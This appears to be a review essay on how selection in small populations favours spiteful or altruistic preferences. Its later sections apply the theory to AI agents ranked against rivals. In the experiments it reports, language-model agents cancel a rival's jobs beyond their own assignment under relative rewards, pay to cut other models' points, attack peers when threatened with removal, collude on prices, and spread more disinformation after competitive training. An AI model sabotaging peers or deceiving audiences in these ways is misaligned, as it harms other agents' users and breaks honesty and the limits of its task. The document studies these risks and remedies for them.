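Altruism had an advantage when the two games were equally common and had k = 0.5 and k = −0.5. This makes sense, because a lone altruist among selfish players gains 0.0018 when k = 0.5, while a lone spiteful player gains only 0.0007 when k = −0.5. But a rare game with strong interactions could have more influence than a common game with weak ones. Players became spiteful even if only about a tenth of their games had k = −0.75 and the rest had k = 0.05. A person who is spiteful in one setting may therefore have acquired the preference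 in another, where it was more advantageous.

When players carry one preference into every game, its effect on payoffs depends on the mix of games. With k at 0.5 and −0.5, rational players with a common weight did better than players with fixed actions when the harmful game made up no more than 70% of play. When it made up 90%, their payoffs were close to the lowest of any population in the simulations.

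These results show that complexity costs can restore altruism and spite, but not that they do so in nature. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost of each extra number to roughly the lowest value at which rational players almost always took over. That was 100 to 200 times the cost of responding rationally, a ratio they admit may look unrealistic. They argue that people develop the ability to reason only once, but have to keep learning and recognizing separate rules for separate situations. Nobody has measured either cost. The gains at stake are also small. At k = −0.5, a lone spiteful player gains 0.0007, which is less than the simulated cost of remembering one more action.

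## Evolving preferences in a finite population: the two forces combined

In Schaffer's model, players harm their rivals because the population is small, but they never adjust to one another. Bester and Güth's players do adjust, but their population is so large that any one rival's success doesn't matter. Competitors in a small field can also adjust to one another. Leininger studied this combination in contests between two players who know each other's preferences.

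### A spiteful player among selfish ones

Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest with r = 1. One is selfish, and the other is spiteful, caring only about how much more they earn than their opponent (α = −1). In equilibrium, the selfish player spends 22.2 and the spiteful one 44.4. The spiteful player wins two thirds of the time and earns 22.2 on average, twice the selfish player's 11.1. Two selfish players would each spend 25 and earn 25 on average.

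Spite therefore lowers the spiteful player's payoff by 2.8 and its rival's by 13.9, exactly five times as much. By Hamilton's condition, this type invades a selfish population if N − 1 is less than 5. In a population of five, the four selfish players average 21.5, less than the spiteful player's 22.2. In a population of six, they also average 22.2, and in any larger population they average more.

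The spiteful player succeeds partly because its rival cuts spending from 25 to 22.2. If the rival didn't know whom it was facing and stayed at 25, the spiteful player would spend 45.7 and earn 18.9, while the rival would earn 10.4. The harm would then be only 2.4 times the cost, and this type could invade only populations of two or three.

### The stable weight in a contest for two

Leininger proved that the stable weight is −1/(N − 1), or −ρ, for any population size, so a weight of −1 is too spiteful for most populations.

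The result is easy to check. Suppose every resident has the weight −ρ, and a mutant's preference leads it to spend u times as much as the resident it meets. In equilibrium, the mutant's payoff minus ρ times its opponent's payoff is

V × [(1 + ρ)² × u/(1 + u)² − ρ].

The fraction u/(1 + u)² is largest when u = 1, so no mutant can do better than to spend what the residents spend.

In a population of five, residents with α = −0.25 each spend 31.25 competing for a prize of 100 and earn 18.75. A selfish newcomer spends less and earns 19.8, which is more than residents earn from each other. But the resident it meets earns 24.7, which raises the residents' average to 20.2, so the newcomer dies out. In an infinite population, that one resident's gain would not change the residents' average, and the selfish newcomer would spread.

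Residents with the weight −ρ spend N/(4(N − 1)) of the prize, which is Schaffer's stable effort for programmed players. Selection on visible preferences thus leads to the same behaviour as selection on strategies. Visibility makes no difference here, unlike in the lake, because two equal contestants hardly respond to small changes in each other's effort. A selfish player's best reply is 25 to a rival who spends 25, 24.8 to one who spends 30 and 24.7 to one who spends 20.

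Leininger's result holds only for two-player contests. When four players compete for 100, each spends less in response to a more aggressive rival, so a player whose spite is visible gains an extra reward. The stable weight on each rival's payoff is then −0.2 even in an infinite population, and each player spends 22.5, compared with 18.75 if all were selfish. A selfish mutant earns 2.0 against these residents, less than the 2.5 they earn against one another. If the four contestants are the whole population, the stable weight is −1/3 and each spends 25.

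### A rule for other two-player games

The same reasoning gives a rule for any symmetric two-player game with smooth payoffs and known preferences. Suppose both players take the same action, and then the first player does slightly more. Let A be the direct effect of each extra unit on the first player's payoff, and H the direct effect on the rival's. The rival responds to each extra unit by changing its own action by b, the response slope. Because the game is symmetric, this response changes the rival's payoff by bA and the first player's by bH. The total effect per extra unit is A + bH on the first player and H + bA on the rival.

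Selection in a finite population counts the rival's gain against the first player at the rate ρ. If the residents' preference is stable, no small change in action can help a mutant, so

A + bH − ρ(H + bA) = 0.

The residents themselves chose their action by weighing the rival's payoff at α and taking the rival's action as given, so A + αH = 0. Replacing A with −αH in the first equation and dividing by H gives

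α = (b − ρ)/(1 − bρ).

In a very large population, ρ is close to zero and α equals b, the stable weight in Bester and Güth's model. If rivals don't respond (b = 0), α equals −ρ, as in Leininger's contests. In a population of two, ρ is 1 and α is −1, whatever the response slope, because only the lead over the rival matters. Each player has already chosen the action that maximizes its lead, so a small response by either player leaves the lead unchanged, and neither gains by influencing the other.

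The numerator adds the two forces, and the denominator corrects for their interaction. In the lake, a spiteful fisher works harder than is best for its own payoff. When it cuts back in response to an even more aggressive neighbour, it recovers some of the income it lost to that neighbour, so the neighbour's aggression does a little less harm.

Biologists have published a rule of the same form for cooperation between relatives. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, modelled pairs who meet many times. Each player is inclined either to help or not, but with probability b it copies its partner's last move instead. Helping costs C and brings the partner B. If R is the relatedness between partners, helpers become more common when

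B/C > (1 + Rb)/(R + b).

If R and b are both 1/2, the benefit must be at least 1.25 times the cost. Adding the two forces without the correction would suggest that any benefit greater than the cost is enough. The actual threshold is higher because a helper's relatives also help more, and the helper then bears the cost of returning their help.

The reciprocal of the right-hand side is the largest cost worth bearing per unit of benefit to the partner, so it is a weight on the partner's payoff. Replacing R with −ρ gives the rule above. This replacement makes sense because a single mutant in a finite population never meets a copy of itself, while residents do meet other residents. In *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule*, Alger and Weibull measure how much more often a type meets its own kind than other types meet it. For random meetings in a finite population, this index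 is −1/(N − 1). The rule also follows from their general condition for stable preferences.

### Shops and fisheries of different sizes

In Bester and Güth's game the response slope itself depends on the residents' weight, since b = k(1 + α)/2. We therefore have to solve this equation and the rule together. The results for shopkeepers who set prices (k = 0.5) and for fishers (k = −0.5) are:

| Population | Rival weight (ρ) | Stable α for shopkeepers | Stable α for fishers |
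|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.37 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.33 | −0.20 |

For fishers, both forces favour spite, so they are spiteful in a population of any size. For shopkeepers, the forces oppose each other. Altruism encourages the other shop to keep its price up, but it also makes a competitor richer. In a population of five, the two effects cancel, so selfish shopkeepers are stable.

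Among selfish shopkeepers, the altruistic shopkeeper from the large population (α = 1/3) raises its own earnings by 0.0018 by being altruistic, and its partner's by 0.0204, about eleven times as much. Because it enriches a competitor so much more than itself, it can invade only if the population has at least 13 members. A milder altruist can invade a somewhat smaller population.

More generally, altruism is stable in this game only if N is greater than 1 + 2/k. When k is 0.9, four players are enough, but when k is 0.1, there must be more than 21. So strategic complements don't guarantee altruism. If players affect each other only weakly, the pressure to outdo a few rivals can easily outweigh the reward for being known as generous.

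The rule finds candidates by considering small changes, so a very different mutant might still invade. That can't happen in this game when k is between −1 and 1, because a single mutant with any other weight does worse than the residents. In other games each candidate needs checking, as it did for larger k in an infinite population.

### Hiding preferences leaves the small population

If players can't see each other's preferences, a mutant's preference doesn't affect what the residents do. So b = 0 for the mutant, and the stable weight is −ρ in every such game. The mutant no longer gains from commitment, but it still gains from harming one of its few rivals.

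The effect of hiding preferences on payoffs depends on the game. In a population of five with hidden preferences, both shopkeepers and fishers have a stable weight of −0.25. Shopkeepers, who would be selfish if their preferences were visible, become spiteful and earn 0.426 instead of 0.444. Fishers become less spiteful and earn slightly more, 0.155 instead of 0.152.

Economists often cite hidden preferences as a reason to expect selfishness. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that when preferences are hidden, selfish preferences are stable in nearly any standard setting, provided society divides into many groups. With few groups, each group's members make up a large part of the competition, and selfish preferences can lose to spiteful ones.

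Preferences are also harder to hide in a small population. In Possajennikov's model with hidden preferences, players still know how common each preference is. If there are only two players, each can work out the other's preference from this. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, avoid the problem by assuming that each player believes everyone else shares its own preferences. This belief is correct in a stable population until a mutant arrives, and players don't adjust to the mutant because they don't notice it.

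### Earning more than one's own group

A spiteful player can earn more than the selfish players it meets without earning more than selfish players elsewhere. In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) compared selfish players with players in the same group who care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the group's average. In several broad classes of games, including many with strategic complements, the players who care about both earn higher material payoffs than the selfish ones.

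Their argument is simplest for two players with strategic complements. Suppose, for contradiction, that in equilibrium the selfish player chooses a, the other chooses b′, and the selfish player earns more. Then a must be a best reply to b′, and under strict complements its advantage over b′ is even larger against a rival who plays a. So the other player could switch to a, earn more and close the gap. That player cares about both its earnings and the gap, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

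With more players, they also require that whoever takes the higher action always earns more, or always earns less, than the others in the group. Fisheries and quantity competition between firms with constant costs meet this requirement. Two-player contests don't fit neatly into either class of games, because a selfish player's best reply first rises and then falls as the rival spends more. Hehenkamp's *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* extends the conditions beyond these classes and applies them to such contests.

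Suppose one shopkeeper cares only about the gap between their earnings (α = −1) and the other is selfish. The first earns 0.406 and the second 0.391, as the theorem predicts. If both were selfish, each would earn 0.444. Spite therefore lowers the spiteful shopkeeper's earnings by 0.038 and the other's by 0.054. The other's loss is only 1.4 times as large, so spite can spread only if these two are the whole population, and the spiteful shopkeeper loses if selection also compares them with shopkeepers in other towns.

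Koçkesen and colleagues apply their result to a finite population in which everyone interacts with everyone else, so the group and the population are the same. They find that a purely selfish population can't last in the games they identify. Leininger objects that this kind of comparison shows only which of two types earns more, not which preference would be stable once it became common.

### Relatives and neighbours

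Competitors are often relatives as well, especially when young animals or people settle near where they were born. Relatedness can turn the weight that selection puts on a rival's payoff from negative to positive. For full siblings in a large population, R is 1/2, and the rule becomes

α = (b + 1/2)/(1 + b/2).

If siblings did not respond to each other's preferences, they would value each other's payoff at half their own, as in Hamilton's theory. If they know each other's preferences, the rule gives a weight of 0.77 for sibling shopkeepers but only 0.23 for siblings who fish in the same lake. The weight is lower for fishers because when an altruistic fisher holds back, even a loving sibling responds by fishing somewhat more.

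Alger and Weibull proved the general pattern for locally stable preferences. If actions are strategic substitutes, the stable weight is below the index of how often types meet their own kind, and if they are complements, it is above that index. In social dilemmas, where each person gains by contributing less than would be best for both, people therefore cooperate less than Hamilton's rule predicts if their contributions are substitutes and more if they are complements (Alger and Weibull 2012, *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*).

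When few young leave home, as in the territory model, relatedness and local competition rise together. Alger and colleagues study both effects in an island model, which divides an infinite population into many small groups with some migration between them. They chose it because our ancestors probably lived for more than a million years in bands of roughly 5 to 150 adults. Preferences are private in the model, so nobody gains by being known as altruistic or spiteful.

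When material payoffs have only a small effect on survival and reproduction, the stable preference in this model generally has three parts. The first is self-interest. The second is a "Kantian" concern for how one would do if everyone in the group acted the same way. For example, a fisher with this concern would ask what would happen if the neighbour fished just as much. The Kantian concern grows stronger as relatedness rises, because relatives are likely to have inherited the same preference and so tend to act alike. The third part is a positive or negative weight on the neighbours' material payoffs.

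The sign of that weight depends partly on the risk of conflict with other groups. When the risk is low, neighbours are mainly competitors and the weight is negative. As the risk rises, prosperous neighbours become more useful because they can help defend the group, and above a critical level of risk the weight becomes positive. Culture can have the opposite effect. If people acquire preferences from successful neighbours, those neighbours compete locally for followers, which can favour antisocial behaviour.

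In the island model, a negative weight on neighbours' payoffs doesn't necessarily make people treat each other worse than selfish people would, because the Kantian concern may outweigh it. Under some further conditions, Alger and colleagues combine relatedness and local competition into a single number whose sign determines whether people end up better or worse off than if they were all selfish.

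Whether people recognize each other's preferences also matters. Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, studied pairs of people who put various weights on the Kantian concern. When preferences are hidden, this weight tends to evolve towards the relatedness between partners. When preferences are visible, the weight also depends on the game and on how people survive and migrate. If people can also adopt different preferences towards different types, they become completely Kantian towards their own type and behave towards others as they would in a well-mixed population. This resembles the secret handshake, except that here the preference itself changes with the partner.

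Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute Alger and Weibull's earlier result, which seemed to show this kind of morality beating ordinary altruism. They found that the definition of stability can be satisfied when no equilibrium exists, and that closing this loophole either lets altruists win wherever the two types behave differently or nearly eliminates the difference in behaviour.

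### Altruism within teams and spite between them

People often favour members of their own group even when an experimenter forms the groups at random. Konrad and Morath asked whether the pressure to outdo a few rivals could explain this. In their model, a population divides at random into two equal teams that compete for a prize. Each team's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and every member of the winning team receives the same amount, regardless of how much effort they contributed.

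In a contest between two teams of two, where each winner receives 120, selfish players would each spend 15 and earn 45. If one of them spends 20, its payoff falls to 44.6 and each opponent's falls to 40.4, but its teammate's rises to 49.6. The player who spends 20 now earns more than the average of the other three, 43.5, although its free-riding teammate earns the most.

The stable effort is 20, which is 4/3 of the selfish effort. This is the same factor, N/(N − 1), as in a contest between individuals. When a player's team becomes more likely to win, the player and its teammate each gain as much as each of the two opponents loses. The other three therefore lose, on net, as much as the player gains, just as when individuals compete for one prize.

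A player will choose this effort if it values winning at 4/3 of what it receives. It could do so by putting a weight of 1/3 on its teammate's payoff and ignoring its opponents, or by ignoring its teammate and putting a weight of −1/6 on each opponent's payoff. A weight of 1/6 on its teammate and −1/12 on each opponent would also work. Konrad and Morath conclude that altruism within the group and spite towards outsiders are substitutes, since a player with more of one needs less of the other.

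The amounts shrink quickly as teams grow. In teams of five, the weight on a teammate can be at most 0.03 if the player isn't altruistic towards its opponents. Konrad and Morath suggest testing this prediction about group size. Their explanation doesn't require relatives to share a team or successful teams to stay together, because the teams could be reshuffled after every contest. It also doesn't require preferences to be visible.

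However, the model doesn't favour altruism towards teammates over spite towards everyone. A player who puts a weight of −1/3 on all three of the others also values winning at 4/3 of the prize, because the pleasure of seeing two opponents lose outweighs the annoyance of seeing one teammate win. This weight is −1/(N − 1) again. Konrad and Morath exclude it by considering only preferences that are never spiteful towards teammates.

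A second kind of choice would separate these preferences. Suppose players can sometimes also give up 1 so that a teammate gains 4. A player with a weight of 1/3 on its teammate would do so and fall behind, because it would lose 1 while the other three gained 4/3 on average. A player with a weight of −1/3 on everyone else would refuse. If the same hidden preferences guided both the contest and these gifts, selection would favour uniform spite.

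Altruism within groups therefore needs further support, such as kinship, conflict that threatens the whole group's survival, or visible preferences. Konrad and Morath describe a model by Eaton, Eswaran and Oxoby that uses visible preferences in an infinite population. In this model, people both produce goods and try to take them from the other group, and altruism can develop around one activity and spite around the other.

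## AI agents selected against a small pool of rivals

The argument so far applies to any process, genetic or not, that keeps or copies whatever scores well. Developers of AI agents run many such processes. They train models on the outputs that did best, reuse the instructions of successful agents and retire agents that perform badly. The Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that selecting agents on their performance relative to others could make them spiteful, because one agent then gains from another's loss.

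### When a ranking rewards harm

When developers rank AI agents, an agent that lowers its own score to harm rivals gains an advantage only if the developers keep or copy agents by rank or relative score, the ranked agents interact, and there are few of them. Developers of game-playing programs selected agents this way in the 2010s, and researchers now run similar tournaments with language models.

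Many AI agents fall outside these conditions. If a developer scores a pricing agent on its own profit, a rival's loss does not by itself raise the agent's score. The agent may still harm rivals as a by-product, as selfish fishers do, or profit from how they react to it, but it gains nothing from ranking above them.

Relative scoring doesn't reward harm to rivals either if the agents never interact. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of this kind. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, answered arithmetic questions for pay. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents were given neither the payment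 rule nor any feedback.

In one version, any answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token of output (a word or part of one) cost one unit. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In another version, tokens were free and wrong answers brought a fine, and accuracy rose to 94%. Selection in the first version favored short answers because they cost less, but they happened to be less accurate, which harmed customers. This is not a case of spite, because no agent could change another's balance.

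### A round-robin of N agents

Suppose N agents each play one match against every other agent. One of them, the attacker, pays c per match to take h from its opponent. It plays N − 1 matches, so its total falls by (N − 1)c. Each opponent meets the attacker only once and loses h. The attacker therefore gains on all of them if

h > (N − 1) × c,

which is Hamilton's condition again. If every match is otherwise worth 10 points to each player, c is 1 and h is 4, the totals are:

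| Agents | Total if nobody attacks | Attacker's total | Each opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| 5 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 | 50 | 45 | 46 |

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. He imagines a tournament in which players occasionally get the chance to remove 100 points from an opponent's score without losing any themselves and without the opponent noticing. Entrants who want a high rank always have a reason to do this, while those whose prize is proportional to their own points have none. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive is fairly weak in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, and stronger in more complex games.

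An agent can have fewer serious rivals than the number of entrants suggests. Suppose forty agents compete for a single first prize, but only two, who are tied, have a realistic chance of winning it. One of them can win by giving up 1 point to reduce the other's score by 2, even though N − 1 is 39. Oesterheld points out that a match between two such leaders is effectively zero-sum, provided they can recognize each other.

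People who enter agents in competitions respond to rankings. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest to build cooperative agents. Teams regularly watched the public leaderboard and adjusted their strategies in response. A few disguised their agents' names to make their designs harder to copy. Hiding a design doesn't raise an agent's own score, but it keeps rivals from catching up.

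### Splitting the pool

Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the entrants at random into two halves. Each agent plays only against agents in the other half, and the organizers rank it only within its own half, so it never plays against its rivals for rank.

In the tournament of four, each agent now plays two matches. The attacker scores 18 points, and the other agent in its half scores 20. The attacker's two opponents drop to 16 each, but this no longer helps the attacker, which finishes last in its half.

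Splitting the entrants into two halves makes the ranking less reliable, because each agent plays fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, each agent faces 20 opponents instead of 39. (Oesterheld gives 19 instead of 20, but each agent plays all 20 agents in the other half.) The loss of information matters most when there are few entrants, which is also when an agent gains most from harming its rivals.

The remedy fails if somebody merges the two rankings. In the example, the attacker's 18 points put it above both of its opponents and above the other three agents' average of 17.3. An attacker beats that average under the same condition as before, h > (N − 1)c, where N counts both halves. The motive for spite returns if outsiders treat the highest overall scorer as the real winner or rerun the full round-robin from published strategies. Organizers could make merging harder by publishing only how far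 each agent finished behind the best in its half, but an observer could still line up the two sets of scores if a simple strategy such as "always defect" appeared in both halves. Publishing only ranks would hide more, but nobody could then tell a close second place from a distant one.

A developer who splits the pool within a training run also has to keep the halves separate when choosing which agents to copy. Filling the next generation with the top scorers across both halves effectively merges the rankings.

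Even a perfect split removes only the ranking motive. In the combined rule for two-player games, it sets ρ to zero but leaves the response slope b in place, so visible spite is still an advantage wherever rivals give way to it. For the fishers in a pool of four, the split would move the stable α from −0.45 to −0.20. For the shopkeepers, it would move it from −0.12 to 0.33, turning mild spite into altruism. The remedy's effect therefore depends on the game and on whether the agents can read each other's preferences.

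### Four routes to a spiteful system

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spiteful agents as those that, at least under some conditions, want to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This excludes an agent that attacks only to win a tournament. It includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group, as well as a constant negative α. The paper describes four ways training could produce such a motive.

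Spite can be a commitment that makes rivals give way, as in the models that followed Bester and Güth. It can also be a direct proxy for reward. When a developer keeps the highest scorer among several interacting agents, an agent that wants the others to do badly will tend to score well, even if the others never learn what it wants. A small round-robin can favor spite in this second way.

A system could instead pick up spite by imitating people, who often take revenge even when they gain nothing by it. *Outraged AI* (2025) tested language models on a game in which an observer can pay to wipe out the earnings of a player who divided money with someone else. It reports that the models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforced fairness. That resembles human behaviour, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that the models learned it from human examples.

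Finally, spite can come from faulty generalization. Suppose agents learn to cooperate under the threat of endless retaliation. If nobody ever defects, the retaliation never happens, so training can't correct its severity. An agent could then finish training disposed to punish far too harshly.

Macé and colleagues propose changes to training for each route. Developers could select agents on absolute performance, reward them for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke spite to penalize it. They could remove games with strategic substitutes from training and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They could also filter human data and instruct the people who provide demonstrations.

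No single change would be enough to prevent spite. Removing strategic substitutes weakens spite as a commitment, but even the shopkeepers, whose prices are complements, become spiteful when they are ranked in a small pool. Scoring agents on absolute performance removes the incentive to beat rivals in the ranking, but it leaves the commitment motive in place.

A selfish player and a spiteful one play zero-sum games identically, as the two ice-cream sellers did, so we can't tell from skilled play which motive the training has produced. The difference would show only later, in a game where both sides can gain. Researchers are using zero-sum games more. *SPIRAL* (2025) has a model play them against itself to improve its reasoning, and *GameSmith* (2026) scales up the method with artificially generated games.

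Macé and colleagues also consider the danger that, under their own proposals, rivals may offer worse deals to a system they believe to be less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how a developer trained the system or may have already committed to a course of action. They also think the changes matter most for systems that have failed to adopt human goals, and that people lose little if such a system is easier to exploit.

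If rivals can't detect a system's spite, removing it does the system no harm, but the spite also can't have helped the system as a commitment. Rivals may be able to detect spite in training, though, even if they can't in later use. Copies of one model that meet thousands of times can learn to predict each other, so training could favour a reputation for spite that strangers would never notice.

### Agents told to outrank others

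Three claims about AI agents need separate evidence: that a selection rule rewards harming rivals, that agents learn to harm rivals as a result, and that what they learn becomes a lasting preference and carries over to new settings. The round-robin calculation establishes the first claim wherever harming a rival lowers an agent's own payoff by a small enough amount. Much of the recent evidence concerns a simpler question, whether existing models harm rivals when their instructions make it worthwhile.

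The closest comparison of relative and absolute reward comes from Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*. Two agents running on the same model each had to finish a software release on a shared system. Each agent's assignment covered only its own release, but the system also let it cancel the other's jobs. In some episodes, the instructions promised an agent reward for its own score. In others, the reward was

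50 + (own score − other's score)/2,

which for two agents amounts to α = −1. One agent started behind. Cancelling the other's job could cut the other's score from 100 to 0, which was worth 50 points under the relative rule and nothing under the absolute one. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent interfered:

| Reward | Options listed for the agent | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
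|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Interference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative score | Interference | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Own score | Interference and its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative score | Interference and its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the list left out interference, no agent interfered under either reward rule, although the tool was still available. When the list included interference but didn't state its effect, the difference in interference between the two rules was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.5. In 88% of the cases of interference, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its own relative standing in its written reasoning.

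These models could therefore work out what a relative reward implies and act on it. But the experiment involved no selection, and the agents had little to lose by doing harm, since the agent that started behind never finished its own release in any of 1,247 episodes. When an agent loses nothing by harming a rival, doing so improves its standing in a pool of any size, so these results are not evidence about small pools in particular.

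Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes, mostly giving harm or unfairness as their reason. Some of these episodes used a second setting, an incident queue, where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine episodes out of ten once the list stated the effect. Kanchi cautions that the samples are small and that Opus 5.5 may have recognized the test. Even so, a relative reward doesn't make every capable model harm its rival.

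Agents that have something to lose can reveal how much they would pay. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight models choose how to divide points between themselves and another model. In one version the options were:

| Option | Own points | Other's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

A player who moves from A to B loses 1 and makes the other model lose 6, which a player with α below −1/6 would accept. In a round-robin, this move would improve an agent's standing in any pool of up to six. Moving from B to C, the player loses another 2 and the other model another 3. Moving from C to D, the player loses another 3 and the other model another 4. These last two moves improve an agent's standing only if it has a single rival.

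Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, while Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalized the other model but also left itself worse off. Mistral Small 3.2 remained cooperative. Choosing B is weak evidence of spite, since an agent that merely dislikes being behind would also prefer it to A. Llama's choices are harder to explain this way. But the instructions described the task as a competitive evaluation and included whether each model was ahead or behind, so the choices may reflect the framing as much as a settled preference. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models questionnaires on envy, but a model's answers about its feelings are weak evidence of how much it would give up to harm a rival.

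In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), models debated in groups after reading that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model rated their messages for boasting, inflammatory language, flattery and attacks on others. The average scores were:

| Task | Four agents, no threat | Four agents, threat | Ten agents, threat |
|---|---|---|---|
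| Factual search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.92 |

This is the closest thing to a test of pool size. The larger group behaved less competitively on all three tasks, as Hamilton's condition would suggest, but it also included six additional models, so size may not explain the difference. Ma and colleagues see no significant effect of group size. Their score also combines attacks on rivals with boasting, which need not harm anyone. In a variant where the debaters voted on the worst proposal, they increasingly gave opponents bad reviews to protect themselves as eliminations went on. This could be because the pool was shrinking or because the debate was getting longer.

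### Markets and tournaments

Language models that set prices or quantities have mostly behaved in the opposite way from spiteful players. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 kept prices above the Nash level and all of them profited. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices 36% above the Nash level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

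Fewer rivals thus meant less aggression, which looks like the reverse of Hamilton's result, but these experiments varied n, the number of sellers in one market, and did not remove sellers for earning less than the others. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which follows a standard design for such experiments, the instructions tell each agent to maximize its own long-run profit. Like the students Friedman and colleagues studied, agents with that goal can gain by holding back together. It is not known whether they would still hold back if the lower earner had to leave.

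Contests for a prize are a natural place to look for overspending. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people beat language models in a Colonel Blotto tournament, but players in that game divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, so they can't overspend. No experiment seems to have tested language models in a Tullock contest.

Some simulations remove the lowest-ranked agents. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six agents on a small grid, where they gathered materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least. Agents could attack and rob each other, so harming a rival could keep an agent alive. Yet agents instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest never attacked or robbed anyone. When agents were instructed to commit sabotage, a third of all actions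 were aggressive and no agent survived.

Kumar and colleagues then let the instructions evolve, and the best set they found produced no aggression. This is consistent with the theory, because selection acted on whole groups that never met. They scored each set of instructions by how well the whole group did, minus a penalty for conflict. All six agents in a group followed the same instructions, so an agent that outlasted another by attacking it could not help its own instructions spread.

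Harming an audience can also lower an agent's own score. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing content. They could see each other's standing and risked a penalty for harmful choices. The least harmful agents finished highest, and nine of the ten would have scored more without their harmful choices.

Harming other players at a loss to oneself has spread as a strategy in at least one simulation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents tended to copy the strategies of more successful agents, and a strategy of punishing others took over when each punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 6. However, the punishers targeted uncooperative behaviour rather than harming others indiscriminately.

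Selection by rank among interacting agents can have opposite effects on different models. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes ran a game in which agents could donate resources to each other. The better-scoring half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. The selection rule was the same for all three models, so their starting tendencies must have mattered. Pilgrim and colleagues add that the newcomers' strategies may have drifted for reasons unrelated to selection, and the experiment had no control group to detect this.

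Four other evolutionary tournaments come close to testing the effect of pool size, but none compares small pools with large ones. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had language models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then let the more successful ones spread. *Not a Monolith* (2026) used the same design for Chinese models, with a population of 12 in every condition. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran seven tournaments with almost 32,000 decisions, but varied how likely a match was to end, not how many agents competed. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) used equations for an infinite population, where an agent gains nothing from a rival's loss, to calculate which types of agent would spread.

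### Harm that training teaches

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the best evidence that competitive training can teach harmful behaviour. El and Zou had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience chose between them. They then trained each model on its winning versions.

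After training, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained version on social media posts. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Across both models, two training methods and five measures of harm, harm increased in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions involved the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose disinformation on social media fell.

The models learned this behaviour from relative success, because training kept whichever version beat the other. But neither version could make the other worse, and the harm fell on the audience. As in the arithmetic market, the ranking did not reward lowering a rival's payoff. El and Zou's results are therefore evidence that competition can make models dishonest, but not that it makes them spiteful.

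There is still no evidence that training on relative scores teaches agents to harm the rivals they meet. Kanchi's agents met a rival, but their relative reward came from their instructions, not from training. Testing Macé and colleagues' proxy route requires an experiment in which agents are trained on relative scores and also meet rivals.

### Whether a preference would last

An agent could learn to harm rivals in a tournament and stop when it ended. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire after the debates, and the models mostly praised the other participants. This is weak evidence against a lasting preference for harming rivals, because the models had not been trained on the debates and the evidence consists only of their questionnaire answers.

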